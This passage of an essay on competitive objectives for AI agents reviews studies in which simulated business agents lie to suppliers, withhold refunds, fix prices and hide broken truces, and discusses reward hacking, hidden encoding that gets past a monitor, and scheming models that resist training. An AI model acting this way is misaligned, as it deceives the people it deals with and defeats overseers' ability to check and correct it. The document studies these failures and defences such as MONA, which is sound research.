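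Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) comes closest. Four agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so an agent loses 0.6 tokens for each one it contributes, while the group as a whole gains. Teo varied the framing of the game and, in a separate test, its ending.

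The models came from the older Qwen 2.5 family. Competitive framing made no significant difference on average, but it lowered the opening contributions of larger models and raised those of smaller ones. In the separate test, the largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more per round when the game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round than when it lasted exactly ten rounds, even though the games with an uncertain end would last only five rounds on average. Announcing the final round made almost no difference.

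Even together, the two tests don't replace the missing experiment, because Teo varied the ending only under neutral framing. The competitive prompt also left the objective's rivalry weight at 0, since it called the other players rivals but told each agent to maximise its own earnings.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) varied only what the agents knew about when the game would end. In each period, two agents chose whether to attack, and any attack ended the game. Every game had a limit of ten periods, but Chupilkin told only some of the agents about it. Conflict broke out in 65% of the 80 games where the agents didn't know the limit and in all 80 where they did. Because the scenario stayed the same, this is a much cleaner test of the endpoint than Payne's. The agents' payoffs also stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of rivalry.

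Experiments with people have similar gaps. Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa recount in *Trust* that in 1958 the psychologist Morton Deutsch had people play a prisoner's dilemma under different instructions. Among participants told to care about the other player's welfare as much as their own, 89% trusted each other, compared with 12.5% of those told to do well and also beat the other player. That difference combines the effects of adding rivalry and removing goodwill. Deutsch had a third group, told to care only about themselves, that is the right comparison for isolating rivalry, but he didn't vary how the game ended.

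In *Indefinitely Repeated Contests* (Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth, 2018), 240 participants competed in pairs for a prize by spending money, over a fixed or random number of rounds. In some sessions one player won the whole prize, and in others the players divided it in proportion to their spending. Theory predicted that a long enough random horizon would reduce spending, but Brookins and colleagues found no significant difference between random and fixed endings. An uncertain end may therefore encourage restraint less in contests than in the prisoner's dilemma. Every participant still had a rival, though, and the prize rule changed only how a player's spending turned into winnings.

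Kanchi's release task could be adapted to fill the gap by having the same two agents prepare a release every week, with each finishing unless the other interferes. The table gives one agent's weekly reward under Kanchi's formula.

| | Peer holds back | Peer interferes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent holds back** | 100 − 50λ | 0 |
| **Agent interferes** | 100 | 50λ |

For any λ between 0 and 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If both agents know which week is the last, backward induction predicts interference every week. If there is always a probability δ of another week, the threat of permanent retaliation can keep both agents from interfering when

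δ ≥ λ/(2 − λ).

The right-hand side is the rivalry weight w. At λ = 0.5, a one-in-three chance of another week is enough to make restraint possible, but at λ = 1 no chance short of certainty is enough, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. An experimenter could test this by running the weekly task at both values of λ, each with a known and a random end. If the models follow the theory, replacing the known end with a random one should make restraint possible at λ = 0.5 and make no difference at λ = 1.

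## Simulated businesses run alone and against rivals

Kanchi changed the agents' reward and kept their situation the same. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has done roughly the opposite with a simulated vending machine business. An agent has to make as much money as it can in a year, either alone or alongside competing agents. Several models have lied to suppliers and ignored customers who were owed refunds, neither of which requires competitors. When they had competitors, they also fixed prices and broke truces.

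### How the two versions work

In Vending-Bench 2, the solo version, an agent starts with $500, as Futurism reports, and runs its business for a simulated year. It negotiates with suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and answers customers' emails. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists the difficulties Andon Labs added to its original test, including dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and demands for refunds. The score is the agent's balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, several times what any of the models below has made.

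In Vending-Bench Arena, each agent runs its own vending machine at the same location. The agents can email each other, trade stock and cooperate. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* notes that each still gets an individual score.

Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the prompt, which tells the agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after one year. This goal has an endpoint and a rivalry weight of 0, so a competitor's loss helps the agent only if it brings the agent money, for example by sending customers to its machine. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes the mission differently, as making more money than the other models. That would be a relative objective, but the quoted prompt doesn't mention anyone else's balance.

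### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

The table summarises what Andon Labs found in four Claude models during 2026.

| Model | Suppliers and customers | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Lied to suppliers, withheld refunds | Organised a cartel, overcharged a rival that had run out of stock |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | No deception found | Joined cartels, threatened price wars |
| Fable 5 (June) | Lied to a supplier | Started cartels, planned to make a rival dependent on it |
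| Opus 5 (July) | Invented rival quotes, ignored refund requests | Broke 11 truces, offered rivals stock in return for control of their prices |

Opus 4.6 made an average of $8,018 when it ran its business alone. It promised a customer a $3.50 refund for an expired Snickers bar and then decided not to send it. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought exclusively from them, and got a 40% discount. In the Arena, it persuaded all three competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. When GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22–75%.

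Opus 4.6 also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and kept its own good suppliers secret. A spiteful agent would do this, but so would an agent that pursued only its own profit, because competitors with higher costs can't afford to undercut its prices by as much.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports better conduct but worse results. The company found no deception or power-seeking, but Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models. In one case it accepted a proposal from competitors and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also warned a price-cutting competitor that the others could outlast it in a price war.

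Opus 4.8 made less money than earlier Opus and Sonnet models when alone, and lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena. Lying less doesn't fully explain these results, because Opus 4.8 also sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and often left its machine mostly empty.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 started every cartel in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 finished last. In one case, it planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price-fixing in AI safety tests* describes another case, in which Fable 5 openly refused to join a cartel while privately planning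 to match the others' prices, which could keep prices high without an agreement.

In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. The higher volume is only part of the explanation, because even after Andon Labs adjusted for it, Fable 5 sent emails about coordination at more than twice the rate of Opus 4.8.

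In the newest of these tests, Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and hid this for a week while it and GPT-5.6 Sol undercut Kimi K3. Opus 5 also began wholesaling without being told to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

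The competitors changed from one test to the next, so these results don't form a clean trend. A model can only join a cartel if another model is willing to form one. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, refused to sabotage its peer in Kanchi's release task.

### Where Opus 5's record balance came from

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished the three-way contest with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechRepublic reports the same competition result but then says that GPT-5.6 Sol won, which is hard to reconcile if both statements describe the same runs.

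The $11,182 may come from the solo version. TechRepublic calls it a record average, and Opus 4.6's record of $8,018 in February was an average over five solo runs. Opus 5's Arena balance would then be separate and probably lower, since agents in the Arena have to share customers and match each other's price cuts. But this is an inference, and both reports attribute the $11,182 to the contest.

If Opus 5 set the record alone, broken truces can't have contributed, because it had no competitors to make truces with. If GPT-5.6 Sol won in the Arena, Opus 5 lost there despite breaking the most truces and withholding refunds. Across six Arena runs, Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655, or about $109 a run if that figure is a total.

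### Why an agent would break a truce

Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, writes that the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol almost immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

An agent with w = 0 can have a good reason to do this because, according to Andon Labs, Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option. Suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day. Three agents that keep to $2.15 sell 10 bottles each and make a profit of $6.50 a day. If one agent drops to $2.14 and takes the whole market, it makes $19.20, which is $12.70 more for each day the others don't react.

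If the others then cut their prices to $1.50 for the rest of the year, the agent loses the $6.50 a day it would have earned under the truce. Each day of undercutting makes up for about two days of that loss, so against that response, breaking the truce is profitable only near the end of the year. An agent that breaks it months earlier must expect the others to forgive it, expect the truce to collapse anyway, or have miscalculated. Concealing the breach, as Opus 5 did, delays the response and so makes the breach more profitable.

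An agent that cared only about its results relative to its rivals' would need even less encouragement, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But the prospect of more sales is enough to explain the agents' conduct, even with a rivalry weight of zero.

### As the simulated year ends

Only the final bank balance counts, so unsold stock, a supplier's goodwill and a truce with rivals are worthless after the last day. An agent that plans ahead should therefore stop restocking in the last weeks, and it has less and less reason to keep its promises.

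There is little evidence on whether this happens. The counts of broken truces and unpaid refunds cover whole runs, so they would not show a rise in December. Andon Labs mentions that Opus 4.8 kept notes with names such as "endgame_plan", which suggests it was thinking about the end, but the plan may have been harmless, such as selling off the remaining stock. Some misconduct clearly wasn't a response to the deadline. In its review of the year, Opus 4.6 listed not paying refunds as a strategy that had saved it hundreds of dollars over the twelve months, and GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its partners as soon as they had agreed to its price.

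Opus 4.8 might behave worse as a run nears its end. When it declined to do something unethical, Andon Labs thought it was usually afraid of the consequences. In one case, it skipped a price agreement because this was risky and probably against the rules. The threat of punishment is weakest on the last day, when there is hardly any time left to carry it out. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, wrote that integrity mattered more than short-term gains from collusion, a reason that applies equally throughout the run. Andon Labs could test for a deadline effect by counting misconduct week by week and comparing the results with runs that end on a random date.

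### CEO-Bench without a competitor, and with 50 days instead of 500

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) varied the competition and the length of the task in separate tests. Its agents run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the score is the cash it has at the end. As in Vending-Bench, the goal has an endpoint and a rivalry weight of 0.

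On the full task, only three of 16 models finished above $1 million in the best of their three runs: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two runs. A simple program that followed fixed rules made $15.8 million.

The competitor in CEO-Bench is a formula rather than another agent. It raises the quality that customers expect, partly on a preset schedule and partly in response to the agent's own progress. If the agent has improved its product by 10 points, the response to that progress raises expectations by 2 to 5 points. When Chen and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, weakening the competitor generally made the task easier, and removing it made the task much easier.

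The competition in this test is a formula, so an agent can't lie to it, sabotage it or propose a cartel to it. The test therefore shows that competition makes it harder to earn money, but not whether it makes an agent less honest.

The formula does measure how long leads last. Competitors copy general improvements quickly but take longer to copy those aimed at a particular group of customers. Fable 5 put 88% of its development spending into targeted improvements, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in all three runs. The stronger agents may have recognised which advantages would last, but three models are too few to show that this is why they did better.

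In the other test, Chen and colleagues cut the simulation to 50 days, and none of the models they tried finished above its starting balance. They conclude that most models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal. The models may instead have had too little time to recover their initial spending, since costs come immediately and revenue can take weeks. Running the rule-based program for the same 50 days would help to distinguish between these explanations.

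The 500-day runs show more clearly how agents treat an endpoint. GPT-5.6 Sol gradually let its customer base fall to zero by day 420 in its best run, and Opus 4.8 had no customers left well before that. Fable 5 kept its customers into the final week, but in a cash forecast on day 469 it assumed that weekly operating spending would drop from $35,000 to $7,000 by the end. Running down the company is sensible for an agent scored on its cash on day 500, but it would hurt an owner who planned to stay in business after that.

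None of this is misconduct, and Chen and colleagues didn't set out to measure any. They report cash, survival and the quality of planning.

### Agents that know they are in a simulation

Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time" in its notes, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". One could argue that these agents were simply playing a game, as a person who is honest at work may bluff at poker. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson replies that nobody has shown that models tell simulations from real operations as reliably as people tell video games from life.

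Fable 5 also behaved as if some of its actions in the simulation mattered. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later proposed it in the same run. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. If it thought simulated victims didn't count, it had no reason to refuse. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily somebody could detect an act rather than how much harm it does. If so, results from a simulation might carry over to real businesses where nobody checks the agent's emails.

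The simulation's design probably also encouraged some of the conduct. Agents could have read the prompt's "whatever it takes" as permission. They could report problems to management, but according to TechRepublic, every report received the same automatic reply and nobody intervened. Chen and colleagues note that a language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench and may reward promises that a real supplier would not believe. A 40% discount for an invented loyalty claim is one example. These features could help explain the contrast with Anthropic's report, only days before Andon Labs published its results, that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

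Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that misconduct is more pronounced in the Arena than in the solo version. Some increase is inevitable, because an agent without competitors can't fix prices or break a truce. To find out whether competitors also make an agent treat other people worse, Andon Labs could compare conduct that is possible in both versions. It already counts refunds in the Arena, so a natural comparison would be the share of money owed to customers that the same model refunds in each version.

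## Giving a competitive objective an endpoint

Several Vending-Bench agents misbehaved even though their task had an endpoint, so a company that adds an endpoint to a competitive objective also has to consider what the agent might do before reaching it.

### Five versions of one instruction

Suppose a company tells its agent to "keep our market share above our competitors'". The agent has rivals, its task has no endpoint, and it may choose its own methods. The table shows five ways to rewrite the instruction.

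| New instruction | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Be ahead on 31 December | Adds an endpoint | Rivalry, choice of methods |
| Reach a 20% share and stop | Adds an endpoint and drops the comparison with named rivals | Choice of methods |
| Lead by five points, with no credit for more | Adds a ceiling | Rivalry, missing endpoint, choice of methods |
| Compete on a budget of £1 million a year | Limits the means | Rivalry, missing endpoint |
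| Hold a mandate that the board renews each quarter | Adds an endpoint every three months | Rivalry, choice of methods |

### Being ahead on a fixed date

An agent that only has to be ahead on 31 December has no reason to build a factory that opens in February. The deadline doesn't make it any less competitive before that date, and it may behave worst in the last few days. If it is two points behind on 29 December, it could sell at a loss, persuade shops to order January's stock early or spread false rumours about a competitor. The complaints and the price war would come in January, after the contest had ended. GPT-5.2 may have shown this kind of deadline effect in Payne's simulated nuclear crises, although the scenarios also differed in other ways.

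*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI systems exploit flaws in their objectives, explains that rewarding only the final state of a long task leaves the earlier steps unconstrained, so agents can find unintended shortcuts.

The company could use the average share over the year instead. A push that adds 12 points in December would then raise the score by only one point. Or it could pick the measurement day at random from the last 90 days, so that a one-day push has a 1-in-90 chance of counting. Both changes make a final push less attractive, but they also give the agent a reason to stay ahead for longer, which brings back some of the pressure that the date removed.

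A company that expects to keep operating into January could score the agent partly on the state of the business at the end of the year. This would discourage the agent from running the business down, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in CEO-Bench. But it would also restore the agent's reason to build a lead that lasts into the new year.

### Reaching a target and stopping

The objective "Reach a 20% share and stop" is partly relative even though it names no competitor, because market share depends on competitors' sales. Suppose the company sells 18 of every 100 units in its market. It can reach 20% by selling 2.5 more units to new customers, or by cutting its competitors' sales from 82 units to 72. The agent can therefore gain from sabotage even if none of the lost customers come to its company. An agent told to "sell 20,000 units" would gain from sabotage only if it brought in customers.

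People may also disagree about whether the agent has reached the target. A maker of oat milk could have 20% of the oat milk market but 1% of the milk market as a whole. Sales estimates published in February might be revised in May. Until the figure is final, the agent has a reason to influence the people who produce it. A chess robot would have a similar reason to influence officials who could still annul its win. The company can reduce these problems by naming the market, the source of the figures and the date on which they become final, and by keeping all three out of the agent's control.

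The company also needs to define "stop". If the agent has to start again whenever the share slips to 19%, its goal is to hold 20%, which is open-ended. If it stops for good after one reading of 20%, the goal has an endpoint, but the agent could reach it through one lucky week.

Even a well-defined share is only a stand-in for what the company presumably wants, a healthy business. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested agents in simple grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. Directly optimising the reward raised the visible score but did not improve the hidden one, and could make it worse.

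### A ceiling on the lead

An agent that earns no credit beyond a five-point lead still needs a larger average lead as a cushion, because chance events move the lead up and down. Suppose the lead in any month follows a bell curve around its average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. An agent that averages a five-point lead then meets the goal in only half of all months. To meet it 95% of the time, the agent needs an average lead of about 10 points, and for 99.9% it needs about 14. Because the rivalry has no endpoint, the agent must maintain this cushion indefinitely.

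Assigning a monetary value to success would limit the cushion. If each month at five points or more is worth £100,000, raising reliability from 95% to 99% is worth £4,000 a month, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% is worth £900. An agent that counts its costs would stop when the next improvement costs more than it is worth, just as a bidder stops at a set maximum price.

The wording also gives the agent more reason to target its closest competitor. Winning a point of market share from that firm widens the lead by two points, while winning one from any other firm widens it by one.

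### A budget for competing

The fixed budgets in O'Neill's dollar auction acted as an endpoint, but a budget of £1 million a year doesn't, because the agent gets another million each January. The agent will also spend the full amount whenever that helps it win, as a bidder told only to win would.

A tight budget can make bad methods more attractive. Suppose adding a point to the lead costs £100,000 through advertising but £500 through a false complaint to a regulator. The less money the agent has, the more it depends on methods like the complaint. The company therefore has to restrict actions as well as spending, for example by forbidding contact with competitors and having staff check every public claim.

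It also has to decide who keeps the profits. If the agent may reinvest them and its funds grow by 10% a quarter, £1 million becomes about £6.7 million in five years.

### Renewals that join together

A quarterly mandate gives the agent a short horizon only if the agent doesn't value later quarters. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for each quarter it runs the business, and the board renews its mandate 90% of the time. If the agent values only the current quarter's reward, it gains nothing from renewal, but if it values the reward from every quarter it will serve, its expected total is 10. Hiding bad news could then double that total to 20 if it raised the chance of renewal to 95%. The chance of renewal works like a discount factor, except that the agent may be able to change it.

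The board could renew agents by lottery, which would remove the reason to hide bad news, but it would then keep agents it ought to replace.

A lead that carries over can also make an agent plan across quarters. An agent that counts only this quarter's results won't build a lead for the next one. But if this quarter's score includes an estimate of what the lead will earn later, as a manager's bonus might, later quarters count again. Training can have the same effect, regardless of the agent's mandate. If developers train the agent on whole simulated years and let December's results reinforce what it did in January, it learns to plan for the year.

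A lead in market share usually carries over to the next contest, unlike a small lead in speed under frequent batch auctions. The board therefore needs an agent that can serve for many quarters but whose objective never covers more than one quarter at a time.

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a theoretical design for such an agent, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets 0 for any remaining steps. Each episode also has a time limit. The next one begins when an operator returns and starts it, and the door locks again.

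The argument that this agent won't seek power in the outside world has four steps:

1. The agent chooses its actions only to increase its reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then it has already received all its rewards for that episode.
4. Affecting the outside world therefore can't help it get more reward.

The agent can still influence later episodes. For example, the operator might act on its advice and change the world in ways that affect later rewards. But the agent has no reason to aim for this, because its objective counts only rewards from the current episode. Starting new episodes doesn't lengthen the agent's horizon, however many the operator runs.

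Cohen and colleagues point out a loophole in this argument. The computer stores the rewards in memory, and the agent might come to believe that its reward is whatever number is stored there. It could then trick the operator into starting something outside the room that later alters the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's experience would not contradict this belief.

Their solution is to make the agent doubt such beliefs from the start. The agent considers a huge number of possible models of the world and gives each a starting weight that is proportional to

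β^ℓ,

where ℓ is how much memory the model can use during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a model that needs ten extra units of memory starts with about a thousandth of the weight. In a dangerous model, outside events can change the current episode's rewards, so the model has to keep track of the outside world while the episode is running. A harmless model only has to keep track of the room, which should take less memory.

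Cohen and colleagues prove that if accurate but dangerous models always need more memory than the true one, the probability that the agent ends up using only harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. Their evidence for the assumption comes from ten simple tasks, in which successful programs tended to use bigger neural networks for bigger environments. They call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak support for a claim about models of the whole world. The proof also covers only the agent's eventual behavior. For the period before that, they argue informally that the agent will soon learn that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

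The operator is still in the room and open to persuasion, so the agent has a reason to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues think people can deal with this by trial and error, such as by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the previous answer. The agent might also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving, which seems right as long as the operator stays calm.

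The endpoint does not reduce rivalry inside the room. If the agent were rewarded for beating a second program there, it would have a reason to persuade the operator to handicap that program.

Nobody could build this agent as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable". Their design for the room includes two near-vacuums, a Faraday cage and explosives that destroy everything if the pressure rises. A company would also have trouble using the agent to compete. The company makes its sales after the door opens, so the operator could reward the agent only for a plan that looked likely to increase market share, not for the company's actual market share.

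### MONA: short steps and long-term approval

A more practical method also rewards plans on how they look in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest

reward now + expected rewards from all later steps.

MONA trains it to choose the action with the highest

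reward now + the overseer's approval.

The overseer, a person or another model, estimates how useful the action will be in the long run without observing its results.

Suppose an agent suggests leasing every warehouse near a competitor. With ordinary training, a rise in market share six months later reinforces the suggestion, even if nobody understood its purpose. With MONA, training reinforces the suggestion only if the overseer thought it was a good idea at the time. The company can keep its long-term aim, because the overseer considers the distant future for the agent. But an overseer who approves of harming competitors will train the agent to harm them, so MONA doesn't lower the rivalry weight.

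MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, through steps that only work together. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval, whereas an ordinary agent also has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. A MONA agent can still gain by impressing the overseer now, but not by preparing to deceive the overseer next month.

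### What happened in the experiments

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The data set had 1,149 problems, and the researchers trained each kind of agent ten times. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, its tests used an already sorted list and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate set of held-out tests.

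The second experiment used invented loan applications. The correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality 100% of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The agent first wrote a summary that left out the nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In five training runs, ordinary agents scored above 0.4 by hiding the nationality in the summary's tone, for example describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference to their decisions.

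A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning it. The agent still used the hidden code, which suggests that the penalty alone doesn't explain why the agents hid nationality. The researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

In the third experiment, an agent moved around a 4 × 4 grid for up to 50 steps and earned 1 point for each of two boxes it pushed into a hole, though the designers wanted it to push in only one. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed in both. Like the agent in the boat race, it earned more by postponing the endpoint.

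Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports that in the DeepMind team's released data, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. MONA also removed the cheating from an agent that had cheated every time before training.

These results depend on the overseer judging actions without looking at their outcomes. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to influence the copy through the summary's tone, and nationality again affected the decisions. A board that renews its agent's mandate after looking at the sales figures makes a similar mistake, because it rewards whatever raised sales, including methods it wouldn't have approved.

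Farquhar and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles quarterly renewals. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed the higher spending limit in half of them. The researchers expected agents that learned from one auction at a time to bid up to their limits, and agents that learned from the whole series to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored collusion, in one case using an opening bid of 0.0001 to signal a high limit and 0.01 to signal a low one, but both kinds of agent eventually bid up to their limits. The researchers blame the complicated training setup, so the experiment is only weak evidence that treating each contest separately makes no difference.

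### The cost in usefulness

In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because a human overseer wouldn't have approved it in advance. A MONA agent can still outperform people. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. With perfect approval, it would find the best possible plan. Real overseers' approval isn't perfect, so the agent misses strategies they don't understand, whether good or bad.

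Rivalry makes this drawback harder to accept. If one company's agent uses only strategies that its managers understand and a competitor's agent has no such limit, the cautious company may lose customers. It then has a reason to loosen the overseer's standards, even if both companies would prefer to keep them.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. Their example is an agent that is trained to make a profit and starts sending ransomware. A basic scan of outgoing code would probably catch it. But if developers used that scan as part of ordinary training, a capable agent might learn to compress the ransomware so that the scan missed it. A MONA agent wouldn't learn this, because compressing the code doesn't make the action look more useful to the overseer.

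MONA doesn't help when an agent can cheat in one step. In the programming task, an agent could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A company's agent could cheat with one email proposing a cartel. The company therefore has to divide the work into steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which takes time.

Human overseers are expensive, so Heath tried replacing the perfect overseer in the grid experiment with a trained model. In the best run, the agent did not cheat, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time. An agent that rarely completes its task has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating means little. Longer training might improve the result, since Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original.

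### Goals that extend beyond an episode

The boxed agent has its short horizon written into the calculation that chooses its actions. Developers of a trained neural network control what training rewards, but the network may learn a goal with a longer horizon. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith asks how this could happen, and calls a goal "beyond-episode" if it extends past the period that training actively pressures the model to optimise over. That period may be longer than what developers call an episode. They might treat each quarter as one, but if April's results affect how training reinforces the agent's actions in March, the agent is learning to plan across both quarters.

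Carlsmith describes two ways beyond-episode goals could arise. In one, a model may pick up such a goal independently of how it is rewarded. Suppose developers train an agent on thousands of simulations that each stop at the end of a quarter. "Gain market share" and "gain market share by the end of the quarter" then lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the second goal over the first. As a loose comparison, evolution didn't directly select humans for caring about the distant future, but some of them do.

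Training may also favour a long-term goal because that goal makes the model work hard for reward. A model whose goal is for its company to dominate the market in ten years might infer that a high score now will give it, or other AIs, more power later. It would then do well in training to advance that goal, even though training never rewarded market dominance itself.

Developers can respond by making the two goals earn different rewards during training. They could let the agent give up 1 point this quarter to gain 10 in the next, but reward only this quarter's points. An agent that cares about the next quarter would take the offer and lose reward, so training would weaken its long-term goal. This should work on an agent that picked up the goal by accident. But an agent that understands its training could refuse the offer to avoid being changed, and it would then look the same on this test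 as an agent with a short horizon.

MONA has the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues say that it removes an incentive to plan multi-step cheating but can't guarantee that the agent won't cheat. They cite Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that a model trained for short-term reward could still learn to plan further ahead on its own. Their experiments don't settle this, because the language models had only two steps per episode and the grid agents were far simpler.

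They also suggest that if developers give a model a lasting "character", it may pursue aims that its reinforcement learning didn't directly encourage. That character could lead an agent to keep competing after its mandate ends, but it could also restrain the agent during the contest, as it may have done when Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to sabotage its peer for a higher reward.
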